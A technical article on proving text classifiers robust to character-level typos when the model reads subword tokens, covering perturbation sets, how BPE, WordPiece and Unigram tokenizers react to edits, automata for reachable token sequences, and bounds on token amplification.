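# Certifying robustness to character edits when the model reads subword tokens

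## Character-level guarantees and subword tokenizers

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. Very small changes to the writing can flip the label. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lists hate-speech detectors, translation systems and spam filters among the systems that attackers have fooled with well-chosen typos and word substitutions.

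A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the model's prediction. Testing a thousand typos shows only how the model handles those thousand, while a certificate covers every typo within the limit, including those nobody thought to test. For images, the limit is usually a small numerical change to the pixels. For text, the natural limit is a number of edited characters, since characters are what people type and what attackers alter.

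Most language models, however, do not receive characters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into units from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and the neural network receives the resulting list of units, or tokens. Write x for the text, T for the tokenizer and f for the network. The deployed system is then

F(x) = f(T(x)).

An attacker edits the character string x, but standard proof methods reason about the subword tokens that the model f takes as input. Much of the difficulty in certifying language models against typos comes from this difference.

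### What a certificate claims

Any guarantee starts from a perturbation set, B(x), which contains all the texts an adversary may produce from x under the stated limits. Jones and colleagues, for example, let the adversary make one edit in every word. The edit may insert a lowercase letter, delete a character, substitute one letter for another or swap two neighbours, provided the first and last characters of the word do not change. These limits still allow 431,842,320 variants of the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable".

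Other researchers limit the total number of edits instead. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the fewest single-unit insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Measured in characters, "boston" is at distance 1 from both "bosfon" and "bostn". Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits on this measure, but Jones and colleagues count it as one, so a limit of "one typo" is ambiguous without a list of the operations it includes.

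Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, write B_r(x) for the ball of all sequences within r edits of x. A certificate of radius r is then the statement

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B_r(x),

together with a proof. The certified radius of an input is the largest r for which the certificate holds there. Some methods prove the statement outright. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and derives the certificate from the vote, estimates the vote from a finite sample, and so its radius can be wrong with a small probability α that the user fixes beforehand. Both Huang and colleagues and the earlier *RS-Del* (2023) state their guarantees in this form, as holding with probability 1 − α.

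The unit being edited matters as much as the operations allowed. Huang and colleagues' definition uses sequences of tokens that a tokenizer has already produced, and *CERT-ED* (2024) likewise applies its random deletions to tokens. A radius of 2 in such a paper therefore means two tokens, not two characters.

A prediction can be certified even if it is wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every message harmless never changes its answer, so it can be certified at any radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the system both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

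### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

The quantity everyone would like to know is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the classifier gives the correct label y for every text in the perturbation set. Jones and colleagues write it as an average over the test distribution:

robust accuracy = E [ min over x′ in B(x) of 1{F(x′) = y} ].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise, so a single misclassified variant among 431 million makes the minimum 0, and the example counts as a failure. Computing this exactly would mean running the classifier on every variant of every test sentence, which is usually infeasible.

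Researchers therefore approach the number from two sides. The first way is to run a heuristic attack, a search that tries some variants and keeps the most damaging. If the attack fails, a harmful variant may still exist among those it never tried. Accuracy under attack can thus only overstate robust accuracy. The other way is to count the inputs for which a proof succeeds. A proof may fail because the classifier really is fragile at that input, or merely because the method of proof is too crude, and so certified accuracy can only understate. For deterministic proofs, on the same inputs and the same perturbation set,

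certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

and for randomized smoothing the left-hand inequality holds up to the error probability α.

An attack alone does not reveal how far true robust accuracy lies below the accuracy measured under attack. Jones and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with a beam search that altered one word at a time and sampled only a handful of variants at each step. Average accuracy across six classification tasks fell from 86.2% to 6.6%. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 6.6%, which is low enough that a more exact figure is unnecessary. For one of their own defended systems, they could also check the whole perturbation set. Accuracy was 73.4% under the same beam search and 71.3% under the exhaustive check, so the search alone would have overstated robust accuracy by about two points. When a perturbation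 set is too large to check in full, the size of this error is unknown and could be two points or fifty.

### How a tokenizer divides a word

Before applying the subword algorithm, a tokenizer usually cuts the text into pieces that are roughly words, numbers and punctuation marks. *Between words and characters*, a survey by Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), explains that this step used to be called tokenization and became "pre-tokenization" once the field needed the old word for the finer split that follows. The subword algorithm then works inside each piece, so no token crosses from one piece into the next. This helps certification, because a wrong letter inside one word leaves the tokens of neighbouring words unchanged unless the edit adds or removes a space or punctuation mark and so moves the cuts. SentencePiece, a Google software package that many models use, can instead treat spaces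 as ordinary characters and let tokens run across them, which helps with languages such as Chinese and Japanese that do not put spaces between words.

Inside a piece, three algorithms are in common use.

**Byte-pair encoding (BPE)** builds words up from single characters. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from data compression. In training, the algorithm counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The recorded merges, in order, are the tokenizer's merge rules. Their toy example has four, with a dot for the end of a word: r + · gives r·, then l + o gives lo, then lo + w gives low, then e + r· gives er·. To tokenize "lower", which the toy training set did not contain, start from its characters and apply the rules in order:

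l o w e r · → l o w e r· → lo w e r· → low e r· → low er·

The result is two tokens. If the word is mistyped as "liwer", the first and fourth rules still apply. The second doesn't, because there is no l next to an o, and without "lo" the third can't apply either. The result is four tokens: l, i, w, er·. One substitution doubled the number of tokens because it prevented a merge that a later merge depended on.

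*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) gives the exact definition: at each step, apply the highest-priority rule that fits anywhere, at the leftmost place it fits, and stop when no rule applies. SentencePiece follows this definition. The Hugging Face library instead applies one rule until it no longer fits anywhere, then looks for the next. The two procedures can disagree on contrived rule lists, but Berglund and van der Merwe prove that they agree whenever earlier rules build every multi-character part that a later rule needs, as is the case for rules learned from a corpus. A proof about T must account for such details because it must hold for the tokenizer that actually runs.

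**WordPiece**, the tokenizer BERT uses, splits a word from left to right, repeatedly taking the longest prefix of the remaining text that is in the vocabulary until nothing is left (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). Fragments that continue a word carry the marker ## and are separate vocabulary entries from fragments that start one. If no entry matches the next part of the word, the tokenizer discards the fragments it has found and replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token.

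Song and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a vocabulary of six entries: a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. The same vocabulary shows how differently two edits to one character can affect the tokens. The word "abcdx" is one token. If z replaces the final x, the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word is a, and the word becomes four tokens: a, ##b, ##c, ##dz. If the x is deleted instead, the remaining "abcd" has no valid division because no entry covers the final d, so the network receives only the "unknown" token.

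**Unigram** treats the division of a word as a question of probability. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, assigns each subword a probability, estimated from a corpus, and scores a division by the product

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_M).

The tokenizer outputs the highest-scoring division, which it finds with the Viterbi algorithm without listing every candidate. With the invented probabilities p(lower) = 0.0001, p(low) = 0.01 and p(er) = 0.02, "low" + "er" scores 0.0002, higher than the whole word. Now suppose the last letter is mistyped, giving "lowet", and the candidates are "low" + "et", with p(et) = 0.001, and "lo" + "wet", with p(lo) = 0.002 and p(wet) = 0.008. Their scores are 0.00001 and 0.000016, so the tokenizer chooses the second. The edit changed the fifth letter, but the token boundary moved from after the w to before it.

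### One wrong letter in "boston"

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, give an example from a real tokenizer. The word "boston" is a single token, but changing the t to an f splits it into three: "bo", "##sf" and "##on". The tokenizer works from the left, taking the longest match in its vocabulary. Because "bosfon" has no entry, the longest match is "bo", and the tokenizer covers the rest with continuation fragments.

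Put the word in a sentence, and suppose for simplicity that every other word is one token.

| Position | "the boston office closed" | "the bosfon office closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | boston | bo |
| 3 | office | ##sf |
| 4 | closed | ##on |
| 5 | | office |
| 6 | | closed |

Three fragments replace the token "boston", and the network learned their representations from other words that contain them. The sequence grows from four tokens to six, which moves the unedited words "office" and "closed" two places later. BERT adds a separate learned vector for each position, so its numerical input for those two words changes as well.

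The edit distance between the sentences is 1 in characters but 3 in tokens, because the token sequence needs one substitution ("bo" for "boston") and two insertions. Compared position by position, the token sequences differ in five places, positions 2 to 6.

Other tokenizers and words behave the same way. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, reports that multilingual BERT splits "doctro", a typo for "doctor", into "doc" and "##tro". In *LiteToken* (2026), the single token "assembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly" when the word is typed with an extra s. *TokSuite* also finds that tokenizers with many whole-word entries tend to be less robust to such noise than those that use small fragments throughout. A plausible reason is that a typo changes the token sequence less when the word is already split into pieces.

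*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random character substitutions with the random removal of whole words. At the same corruption rate, the character noise caused 4 to 10 times as much edit distance in tokens. Part of that difference arises because character noise hits more words. If each character changes with probability 0.1, a five-letter word stays intact only about 59% of the time, so the noise hits roughly 41% of such words, against 10% under word removal. The ratio therefore does not measure the damage per edit. It is also an average over random noise, while a certificate has to hold for the worst edit an adversary can find. How far a single edit can spread in the worst case depends on the tokenizer and has to be bounded rather than measured.

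### Why a proof about the network does not reach the text

A proof about f has the following form. Choose a set Z around the token sequence T(x), and show that f(z) = f(T(x)) for every z in Z. The user needs something else, namely that f(T(x′)) = f(T(x)) for every text x′ in B(x). The first statement implies the second if

{ T(x′) : x′ in B(x) } ⊆ Z.

The set on the left contains the reachable token sequences, those that the tokenizer can output for some permitted text. Unless someone has shown that the inclusion holds, the proof about f establishes nothing about typos, even if that proof is correct.

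The inclusion does not hold automatically, because a small change to the text can be a larger change to the tokens. In the boston example, let Z be all token sequences within edit distance 2 of the original sentence. Z allows someone to replace "boston" with any other entry in the vocabulary and then delete "closed", but it does not contain the sentence with "bosfon", which is at distance 3. Z also contains many sequences that no one-letter typo could produce, including some that T never outputs for any text. Kudo shows five different token sequences that all spell "Hello World", of which a deterministic tokenizer outputs at most one. A token-level proof can therefore require more of the network than necessary and still fail to cover the typo it was meant for.

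Moving the proof from tokens to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the network, does not help. Many robustness methods consider a neighbourhood of small changes to those numbers. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) plots where edited sentences land relative to such a neighbourhood. Most word-level edits stay inside it, but many character-level edits fall outside, particularly deletions and other edits that break a token. Changes of letter case mostly stay close because the word usually remains one token. Huang and colleagues write that guarantees in embedding space typically fail to cover edit-distance perturbations of any magnitude.

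### The diagnosis of 2020

Jones and colleagues had described the obstacle six years before that plot, while explaining which defences they could not use as baselines. One was adversarial training by projected gradient descent, which adjusts the numerical input step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error, keeps it within the permitted region, and trains the network on the result. They wrote that it "cannot currently be applied to BERT" because subword tokenization maps different perturbations to different numbers of tokens. A gradient indicates how to adjust the values that represent existing tokens, but not how to replace one token with three.

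The other was certified training, in which the network learns to minimise a guaranteed bound on its error over the whole perturbation set. The bound usually comes from interval bound propagation, which encloses all possible inputs in a box and computes guaranteed output ranges layer by layer. This had already worked for a small convolutional network against up to three character substitutions, which leave the input's length unchanged. Jones and colleagues attributed its failure on BERT to the same tokenization problem and to non-monotonic activation functions, which made the bounds intractable to compute.

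They also pointed out that the computed ranges widen as they pass through more layers, and in a network as deep as BERT the ranges become too wide to exclude anything. Replacing the tokenizer would not fix this.

The first half of the diagnosis is out of date. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found a way to run a gradient search for typos. They divide the target word into at least three fragments in advance, hold the outer ones fixed, and search over replacements for the middle, so the number of slots stays constant. *Small Data, Big Noise* uses gradients in training. It defines the set of all single-character variants of a sentence and uses the gradient to pick a damaging one. Both methods are useful for attacking or hardening a model. As evidence of robustness, their results belong on the right-hand side of the inequality above, because a gradient search that finds no harmful typo has still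 covered only part of the perturbation set.

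## Specifying the edits and computing the token sequences they produce

Certification starts with defining the perturbation set B(x) and then finding the token sequences that its strings produce. For one edit in one word, a short program can list every variant and tokenize it. With several edits, or one edit in each word of a sentence, the list soon becomes too long to write out, but a finite automaton can describe it more compactly.

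### Choosing the edits

Five choices fix the set:

- which operations the adversary may use (insertion, deletion, substitution, perhaps swapping two neighbours);
- which characters an edit may introduce;
- whether edits may touch spaces and punctuation;
- whether the limit applies to the whole text or to each word;
- whether the limit counts characters or bytes.

Lowercase letters are a reasonable alphabet for modeling typing mistakes. A deliberate attacker can also use digits, accented letters and Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones, and Unicode has room for 1,112,064 characters. A certificate for edits with lowercase Latin letters does not cover a Cyrillic "а" inserted in an English word.

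The choice between characters and bytes matters because software stores text as bytes, and UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one to four bytes per character. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the hugging-face emoji, which takes four bytes (f0 9f a4 97). Replacing a letter with that emoji is one edit in characters but four in bytes (one substitution and three insertions). A certificate of radius 1 over bytes therefore does not cover this edit, while a radius of 4 bytes covers every single-character edit. Byte edits can also produce strings that nobody can type. Deleting the emoji's last byte leaves f0 9f a4, which is not valid UTF-8, and many software packages suppress the resulting error.

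### Edits that move the pre-tokenizer's cuts

An edit to a space changes the pieces inside which the subword algorithm works. With a pre-tokenizer that cuts at spaces and punctuation, as BERT's does, the effect looks like this:

| Edit | Text | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| none | the boston office | the / boston / office |
| insert a space | the bos ton office | the / bos / ton / office |
| delete a space | the bostonoffice | the / bostonoffice |

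After the deletion, the subword algorithm divides a twelve-letter piece, and a token can now cross the old boundary. The tokens for "office" may change even though the adversary altered none of its letters.

Punctuation can have similar effects. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer has a rule that separates the possessive ending, so "Inc's" becomes `Inc` and `'s`. Adding a full stop to make "Inc.'s" changes the pieces to `Inc`, `.'` and `s`. Vieira and colleagues describe this behaviour and think it is probably unintended.

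Even deleting a letter can change token boundaries elsewhere in the text. Vieira and colleagues tokenize "Hi," followed by two line breaks and the letter I. GPT-2's tokenizer splits this into five tokens, including one for each line break. Without the I, the line breaks end the text, so the pre-tokenizer keeps them together, BPE merges them, and the text has three tokens. A ban on editing spaces and punctuation would not have prevented this.

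Jones and colleagues' rules exclude all of these cases for ordinary words. Their adversary can insert only letters and cannot change a word's first or last character, so each word remains a single piece. The tokens of an edited sentence are then the tokens of its edited words in order, and an analyst can study each word separately. A certificate that also allows edits to spaces covers more edits but requires analysing neighbouring words together.

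### Counting the variants

Take a word of n letters, no two neighbours alike, and an alphabet of s letters. One edit can produce:

- n(s − 1) substitutions, since each letter can become any of the s − 1 others;
- n deletions;
- n(s − 1) + s distinct insertions.

The number of insertions needs some explanation. There are n + 1 places to insert a letter and s letters to choose from, which gives (n + 1)s combinations. But inserting a second t just before the t in "boston" gives the same string as inserting it just after. Each of the n letters causes one such duplicate, and (n + 1)s − n equals n(s − 1) + s. The total is

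n(s − 1) + n + n(s − 1) + s = n(2s − 1) + s.

For "boston", with n = 6 and s = 26, a single edit can produce 332 different strings, of which 150 come from substitutions, 6 from deletions and 176 from insertions. In a word with a doubled letter, such as "office", deleting either f gives the same string, so the count falls by one. If the adversary may use any Unicode character, the formula gives more than 14 million variants of "boston".

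The same counting reproduces the 431,842,320 variants that Jones and colleagues report for "the movie was miserable". Suppose a word has k letters between its first and last. Their rules allow k(s − 1) substitutions, k deletions, k(s − 1) + s insertions and k − 1 swaps. Together with the unedited word, that makes s(2k + 1) possibilities. The four words have 1, 3, 1 and 7 inner letters, so the number of sentences is

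78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320.

If the adversary could make only one edit in the whole sentence, the numbers would be added instead of multiplied, giving 725 sentences including the original. A program can run a classifier on all of them in moments. Whether the limit is one edit per word or one edit per text therefore often determines whether an exhaustive check is possible.

### How many tokens the variants have

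Joining BPE tokens gives back the original text, so different texts have different token sequences, and the 332 variants of "boston" produce 332 sequences. WordPiece can produce fewer because it replaces any word it cannot split into tokens from its vocabulary with the same "unknown" token.

In examples that Vieira and colleagues print from GPT-2's tokenizer, lowercase "the" without a space before it is one token. Deleting its first or last letter leaves "he" or "th", each of which is also one token. Replacing the "e" with an "x" gives "thx", which is two tokens, "th" and "x". These three of the 179 one-edit variants show that an edit may or may not change the number of tokens.

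For the four toy merge rules of Sennrich and colleagues (r + ·, l + o, lo + w, e + r·, where the dot marks the end of a word), it is easy to go through every variant. Assume that all 26 letters are in the vocabulary. The word "lower" has two tokens, low and er·, and its 281 one-edit variants divide as follows:

| Tokens | Deletions | Substitutions | Insertions | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
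| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | loer → lo, er· |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 52 | 105 | lover → lo, v, er· |
| 4 | 0 | 75 | 50 | 125 | liwer → l, i, w, er· |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 49 | lowers → low, e, r, s, · |

The location of the typo matters more than the letter typed. Replacing l or o prevents the merges that make "lo" and "low" and always gives four tokens. Replacing r also gives four, because it prevents two merges at the end of the word. Replacing w or e prevents only one merge and gives three tokens. The ordinary word "lowers" produces one of the longest token sequences because "er" merges only at the end of a word under these rules.

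### Combinations that no edit produces

Many proof methods require a fixed number of positions, each with its own list of possible inputs. Reachable token sequences do not fit that format, partly because their lengths differ. Even sequences of the same length do not fit, as the two-token sequences in the example show. The word "lower" gives low, er·. Deleting the w gives lo, er·, and deleting the e gives low, r·. The first position can therefore hold low or lo, and the second can hold er· or r·. A proof method that varies each position independently must also cover lo, r·, which spells "lor". No single edit produces that word, because it is two deletions away from "lower".

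In a three-token sequence, the first position can hold 28 different tokens, the second 27 and the third 3. This allows 2,268 combinations, but a single edit can produce only 105 of them. The others include lo, w, er·, which spells the permitted text "lower" but cannot occur because the tokenizer would merge lo and w.

A token sequence z must therefore satisfy two conditions to be reachable. Writing join(z) for the text that its tokens spell, the reachable set is

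R(x) = { z : join(z) is in B(x), and T(join(z)) = z }.

The sequence lo, r· fails the first condition, and lo, w, er· fails the second. A proof covering all 2,268 combinations would still be valid for the three-token variants, but the attempt to prove it may fail because of a sequence the network would never receive.

For BPE, Vieira and colleagues found a simple way to check the second condition. They prove that a BPE tokenizer can output a sequence if and only if it can output every pair of neighbouring tokens in that sequence. Here the tokenizer cannot output lo followed by w, so it cannot output any sequence containing that pair. The check needs no automaton and takes time proportional to the length of the sequence. However, it does not account for the pre-tokenizer, which can make a pair possible or impossible depending on what follows it. In GPT-2, for example, two separate line-break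 tokens in a row are possible when a letter follows them but impossible at the end of the text.

The limit on edits applies across the whole text or word, so the first condition cannot be checked pair by pair. After lo, one edit has been used, so only an unedited ending may follow. Any exact description of the set must track the edits used so far.

### An automaton for the edited texts

A finite automaton can do this. It consists of states connected by labelled arrows, and it accepts a text if some path from the start state to a final state spells that text. For a text of n characters and at most r edits, give each state two numbers: i, the number of original characters dealt with so far, and e, the number of edits used. The arrows from state (i, e) are:

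- read the next original character and go to (i + 1, e);
- read a different character and go to (i + 1, e + 1), which is a substitution;
- read any character and go to (i, e + 1), which is an insertion;
- read nothing and go to (i + 1, e + 1), which is a deletion.

No arrow leads beyond e = r, so the automaton has (n + 1)(r + 1) states, and 12 states are enough to describe "lower" and its 281 variants. The saving is larger when the limit applies to each word separately, because the automata for the words can be joined end to end. An automaton with fewer than 60 states accepts all 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable".

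In this form, a state may have two arrows for the same letter, since an l may be the expected l or an inserted one. The constructions below need a deterministic automaton, which has at most one arrow per letter from each state. A standard procedure makes the automaton deterministic, and for a fixed number of edits its size still grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

### Tokenizing all the texts at once

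A finite-state transducer is an automaton whose arrows carry an output as well as an input, so it rewrites what it reads. Composing an automaton with a transducer runs all the texts that the automaton accepts through the transducer at once. If a transducer can implement the tokenizer, composing it with the edit automaton gives the reachable set of token sequences without listing any texts.

It is not obvious that BPE can take this form. A transducer reads from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, while BPE jumps around the text, merging whichever pair has the highest priority. Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, rely on the rule-by-rule version of BPE that the Hugging Face library also uses. A single rule is easy to apply from left to right. They give each rule a + b its own transducer with three states, which they call a merge gadget:

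1. In the initial state, the gadget copies every symbol except a. On reading a, it outputs nothing yet and moves to the active state.
2. In the active state, b completes the merge, so the gadget outputs ab and returns to the initial state. On another a, it outputs the a it was holding and stays.
3. On any other symbol, or at the end of the text, it outputs the a it was holding and moves to the abort state, which copies the symbol and returns to the initial state.

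For example, the gadget for l + o merges the first two letters of "lower" into the single symbol lo. In "liwer", it holds the l, reads the i, and outputs both letters unchanged. A rule that joins a symbol to itself, such as a + a, needs a slightly different gadget because when it is holding one a, the next a should complete the merge.

With A for the edit automaton and G₁ to Gₖ for the gadgets in order of priority, the reachable sequences are those accepted by

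Min(Proj(A ∘ G₁ ∘ G₂ ∘ … ∘ Gₖ)).

The circle stands for composition, Proj keeps only the outputs, and Min reduces the result to the smallest equivalent automaton. Cognetta and Okazaki work through the text "bcababcc" with the rules a + b, b + c, c + c and ab + c. The successive results are

b c ab ab c c → bc ab ab c c → bc ab ab cc,

and the last rule finds nothing to merge, because c + c has already used the c it needs. Deleting the final c from the text changes that. The rule c + c no longer applies, ab + c does, and the tokens become bc, ab, abc. Composition follows such interactions automatically, for every edited text in the set.

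### Building the token automaton step by step

*Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe, 2024) reaches the same result by modifying the automaton directly. (DFA stands for deterministic finite automaton.) To apply a rule u + v, the algorithm finds each state that an arrow labelled u enters and an arrow labelled v leaves, and adds an arrow labelled uv that bypasses that state. To prevent paths that still read u and v separately, it then copies the state without its v arrow and redirects the u arrows to the copy.

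Applying the four toy rules to the texts "lower", "loer" and "lowr", each followed by the end-of-word dot, shows why the copy is necessary. The table omits states and arrows that are no longer part of any complete path.

| Rule applied | Arrows in the automaton |
|---|---|
| none | 0 –l→ 1, 1 –o→ 2, 2 –w→ 3, 2 –e→ 4, 3 –e→ 4, 3 –r→ 5, 4 –r→ 5, 5 –·→ 6 |
| r + · | 0 –l→ 1, 1 –o→ 2, 2 –w→ 3, 2 –e→ 4, 3 –e→ 4, 3 –r·→ 6, 4 –r·→ 6 |
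| l + o | 0 –lo→ 2, 2 –w→ 3, 2 –e→ 4, 3 –e→ 4, 3 –r·→ 6, 4 –r·→ 6 |
| lo + w | 0 –low→ 3, 0 –lo→ 2′, 2′ –e→ 4, 3 –e→ 4, 3 –r·→ 6, 4 –r·→ 6 |
| e + r· | 0 –low→ 3, 0 –lo→ 2′, 2′ –er·→ 6, 3 –er·→ 6, 3 –r·→ 6 |

Only the third rule requires copying a state. Before it is applied, either w or e can follow lo. State 2′ is a copy of state 2 without the w arrow, so lo can still begin "loer" but can no longer be followed by a separate w. The final automaton has three paths: low, er·; low, r·; and lo, er·. It excludes lo, r·, which a free choice at each position would have allowed.

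The algorithm needs a merge list in which earlier rules build every multi-character part that a later rule uses. This property makes the SentencePiece and Hugging Face procedures agree. Berglund and colleagues show that without it the automaton may match neither procedure. According to Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's list has the property, but the list for Llama, Meta's family of language models, does not. A certificate for Llama would therefore need another construction or a separate proof.

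### Sizes and running times

Composing all the gadgets at once could triple the number of states for each rule. Thirty rules could multiply it by about 2 × 10¹⁴, and real tokenizers have tens of thousands of rules. Cognetta and Okazaki avoid this growth by projecting and minimising after each gadget. They prove that the resulting automaton has on the order of k|A|³ states, where k is the number of rules and |A| is the initial number of states.

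Berglund and colleagues prove a tighter limit of n + k|D| states, where n is the initial number of states, |D| is the number of rules, and k is the largest number of different states that arrows with the same label enter. In an edit automaton, k can be almost as large as n, since the adversary may insert the same letter nearly anywhere. For 30 initial states and 50,000 rules, which is about how many rules GPT-2 has, the limit is roughly 1.5 million states. Cognetta and Okazaki's bound is on the order of 1.35 billion.

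The running time of the second algorithm is at most proportional to |Q||Γ||D|², where |Q| is the initial number of states and |Γ| is the vocabulary size. For the same example, this bound is nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, too many to be practical. The actual running time for one edited word should be far lower, because a rule changes the automaton only if its two parts are adjacent in some variant, and most of the 50,000 rules join fragments that no variant of "lower" contains. Neither paper measures this, and both report bounds instead of automaton sizes for real tokenizers.

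Published sizes exist for related constructions. Vieira and colleagues calculate that an automaton accepting every GPT-2 token sequence would have about 50,000 states and nearly 2.5 billion transitions, because almost any token can follow any other. They test pairs of tokens when needed instead of building it. A certificate doesn't need this automaton either, since it concerns the variants of one text. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller transducer for the opposite direction, from GPT-2 tokens back to bytes, with 75,723 states and 125,979 transitions. Decoding is simpler because each token spells the same bytes whatever its neighbours are.

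### WordPiece, pre-tokenizers and a safe fallback

WordPiece suits a transducer better than BPE does because it works from left to right. Cognetta and Okazaki follow Song and colleagues in storing the vocabulary as a tree of prefixes. When the next letter does not continue any entry, a "failure" arrow outputs the longest tokens matched so far and moves to the place in the tree for the remaining letters. Their version assumes that every character is itself a vocabulary entry and does not distinguish fragments with the ## marker from those without, though they write that adding the marker is easy. A transducer for BERT would also have to reproduce the "unknown" token.

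Software can introduce errors even when the construction is correct. Cognetta and Allauzen (2025), in *Tutorial*, implement WordPiece in OpenFST, a widely used library for transducers. They show that the obvious way of composing with failure arrows gives wrong results because the library discards the outputs on those arrows. In their test, the program returned the sequence b when the correct answer was c, b. They fix this by encoding the outputs as weights, which the library accumulates correctly. Such a mistake would be serious for a certificate, because the proof would cover a set that omits real token sequences. A simple safeguard is to tokenize a few thousand random variants with the deployed tokenizer and check that the automaton accepts every result.

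The pre-tokenizer needs its own transducer, placed before the one for BPE. Vieira and colleagues describe this as the complete solution and leave it for future work. In their experiments, they ran the pair test on a corpus and made exceptions for the pairs it wrongly rejected. A certificate could be false if the test also wrongly rejects a possible pair that never appeared in the corpus, whereas wrongly accepting some impossible pairs would only make a certificate harder to obtain. Writing the rules as a transducer seems feasible for at least some pre-tokenizers. *Transducing Language Models* does so for the word-splitting rules of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text, with a transducer that has 479 states.

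If the tokenizer cannot be modeled exactly, a larger set of sequences can be used instead. Cognetta and Okazaki also construct an automaton that accepts every way of dividing the permitted texts into vocabulary entries, not only the divisions the tokenizer produces. This set contains the true sequences whatever the merge rules and pre-tokenizer are, provided that the tokenizer does not alter the text first or output "unknown" tokens. But it also contains a great many others, and the network would have to give the same answer on all of them. With the toy vocabulary, the unedited word "lower" alone has nine divisions. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds for "Hello, world" in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

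None of these works applies its automata to robustness certificates. Cognetta and Okazaki developed theirs for guided generation, which restricts a language model's output to a given pattern, such as a valid date. Berglund and colleagues propose searching tokenized text and checking whether a token sequence is valid, and Vieira and colleagues wanted to stop language models from assigning probability to impossible sequences. To use these constructions for certification, one would replace the pattern with an edit automaton, which requires no new theory. This would give a set Z that provably contains every reachable token sequence. One would still have to prove that the network gives the same answer on every sequence in Z, and a network does not take an automaton as input.

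## Bounding how many tokens one edit can change

Some methods prove that a classifier gives the same answer on every token sequence within a certain edit distance of the original, so they do not need the exact set of token sequences that character edits can produce. To apply such a proof to typos, we need to know how many token edits a single character edit can cause.

### From token edits to character edits

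Write d for the edit distance between two token sequences. The amplification factor of a tokenizer T is

K = the largest value of d(T(x), T(x′)) over all texts x and x′ that are one character edit apart.

If one edit can change arbitrarily many tokens, K is infinite.

Suppose a certificate covers r token edits around T(x), and an adversary makes k character edits. Making the edits one at a time gives a chain of texts x = x₀, x₁, …, x_k = x′, each one edit away from the next. The distance from the start of the chain to the end is at most the sum of the steps, so

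d(T(x), T(x′)) ≤ d(T(x₀), T(x₁)) + … + d(T(x_{k−1}), T(x_k)) ≤ kK.

The edited text is therefore inside the certified region whenever kK ≤ r, and the largest k that satisfies this is

k = floor(r / K).

With r = 5 and K = 9, floor(5/9) = 0, so a certificate that covers five arbitrary token edits would not cover one typo. With K = 3 it would cover one typo, and with K = 1 it would cover five.

The rule holds only if K is the maximum over all texts, because the chain passes through texts other than x. The largest change that one edit can cause in x itself supports a claim about one edit to x, but not about two. The token certificate must also allow insertions, deletions and substitutions together. The typo "bosfon" adds two tokens, so a certificate for substitutions alone does not cover it at any radius.

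The length of the text also limits r. N substitutions can turn a text of N tokens into any other text of N tokens, so a certificate of radius N would require the classifier to give every such text the same label, which hardly any useful classifier does. In practice r is below N, so with K = 9 a text needs at least ten tokens for this method to certify robustness to a single typo.

### Moving boundaries and changing tokens

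*The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) defines two measures of how an edit changes a tokenization. Boundary movement is how far into the text the edit still changes where tokens begin and end. Token edit distance compares the lists of tokens before and after the edit, ignoring where each token lies in the text. The two measures can differ greatly, and only token edit distance enters K.

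Three small sets of merge rules show this. Here (u, v) means "join u and v", with the highest-priority rule first.

| Merge rules | Tokens before the edit | Edit | Tokens after the edit | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | aa, aa, aa | put a in front | aa, aa, aa, a | 1 |
| (a, b) | ab | insert c in the middle | a, c, b | 3 |
| (c, ab), (ab, c), (a, b) | abc, abc, abc | put c in front | cab, cab, cab, c | 4 |

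With the single rule (a, a), the tokenizer pairs the letters from the left. An extra a at the front moves every boundary, however long the text is, because the second letter of each old pair now joins the first letter of the next. But the token list only gains one a at the end, so the token edit distance is 1. An engineer updating a stored tokenization after this edit would have to recompute all of it, but a certificate for one token edit would still hold.

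The rule (a, b) shows the opposite case. The edit affects only one token but requires three token edits: replacing ab with a, inserting c, and inserting b.

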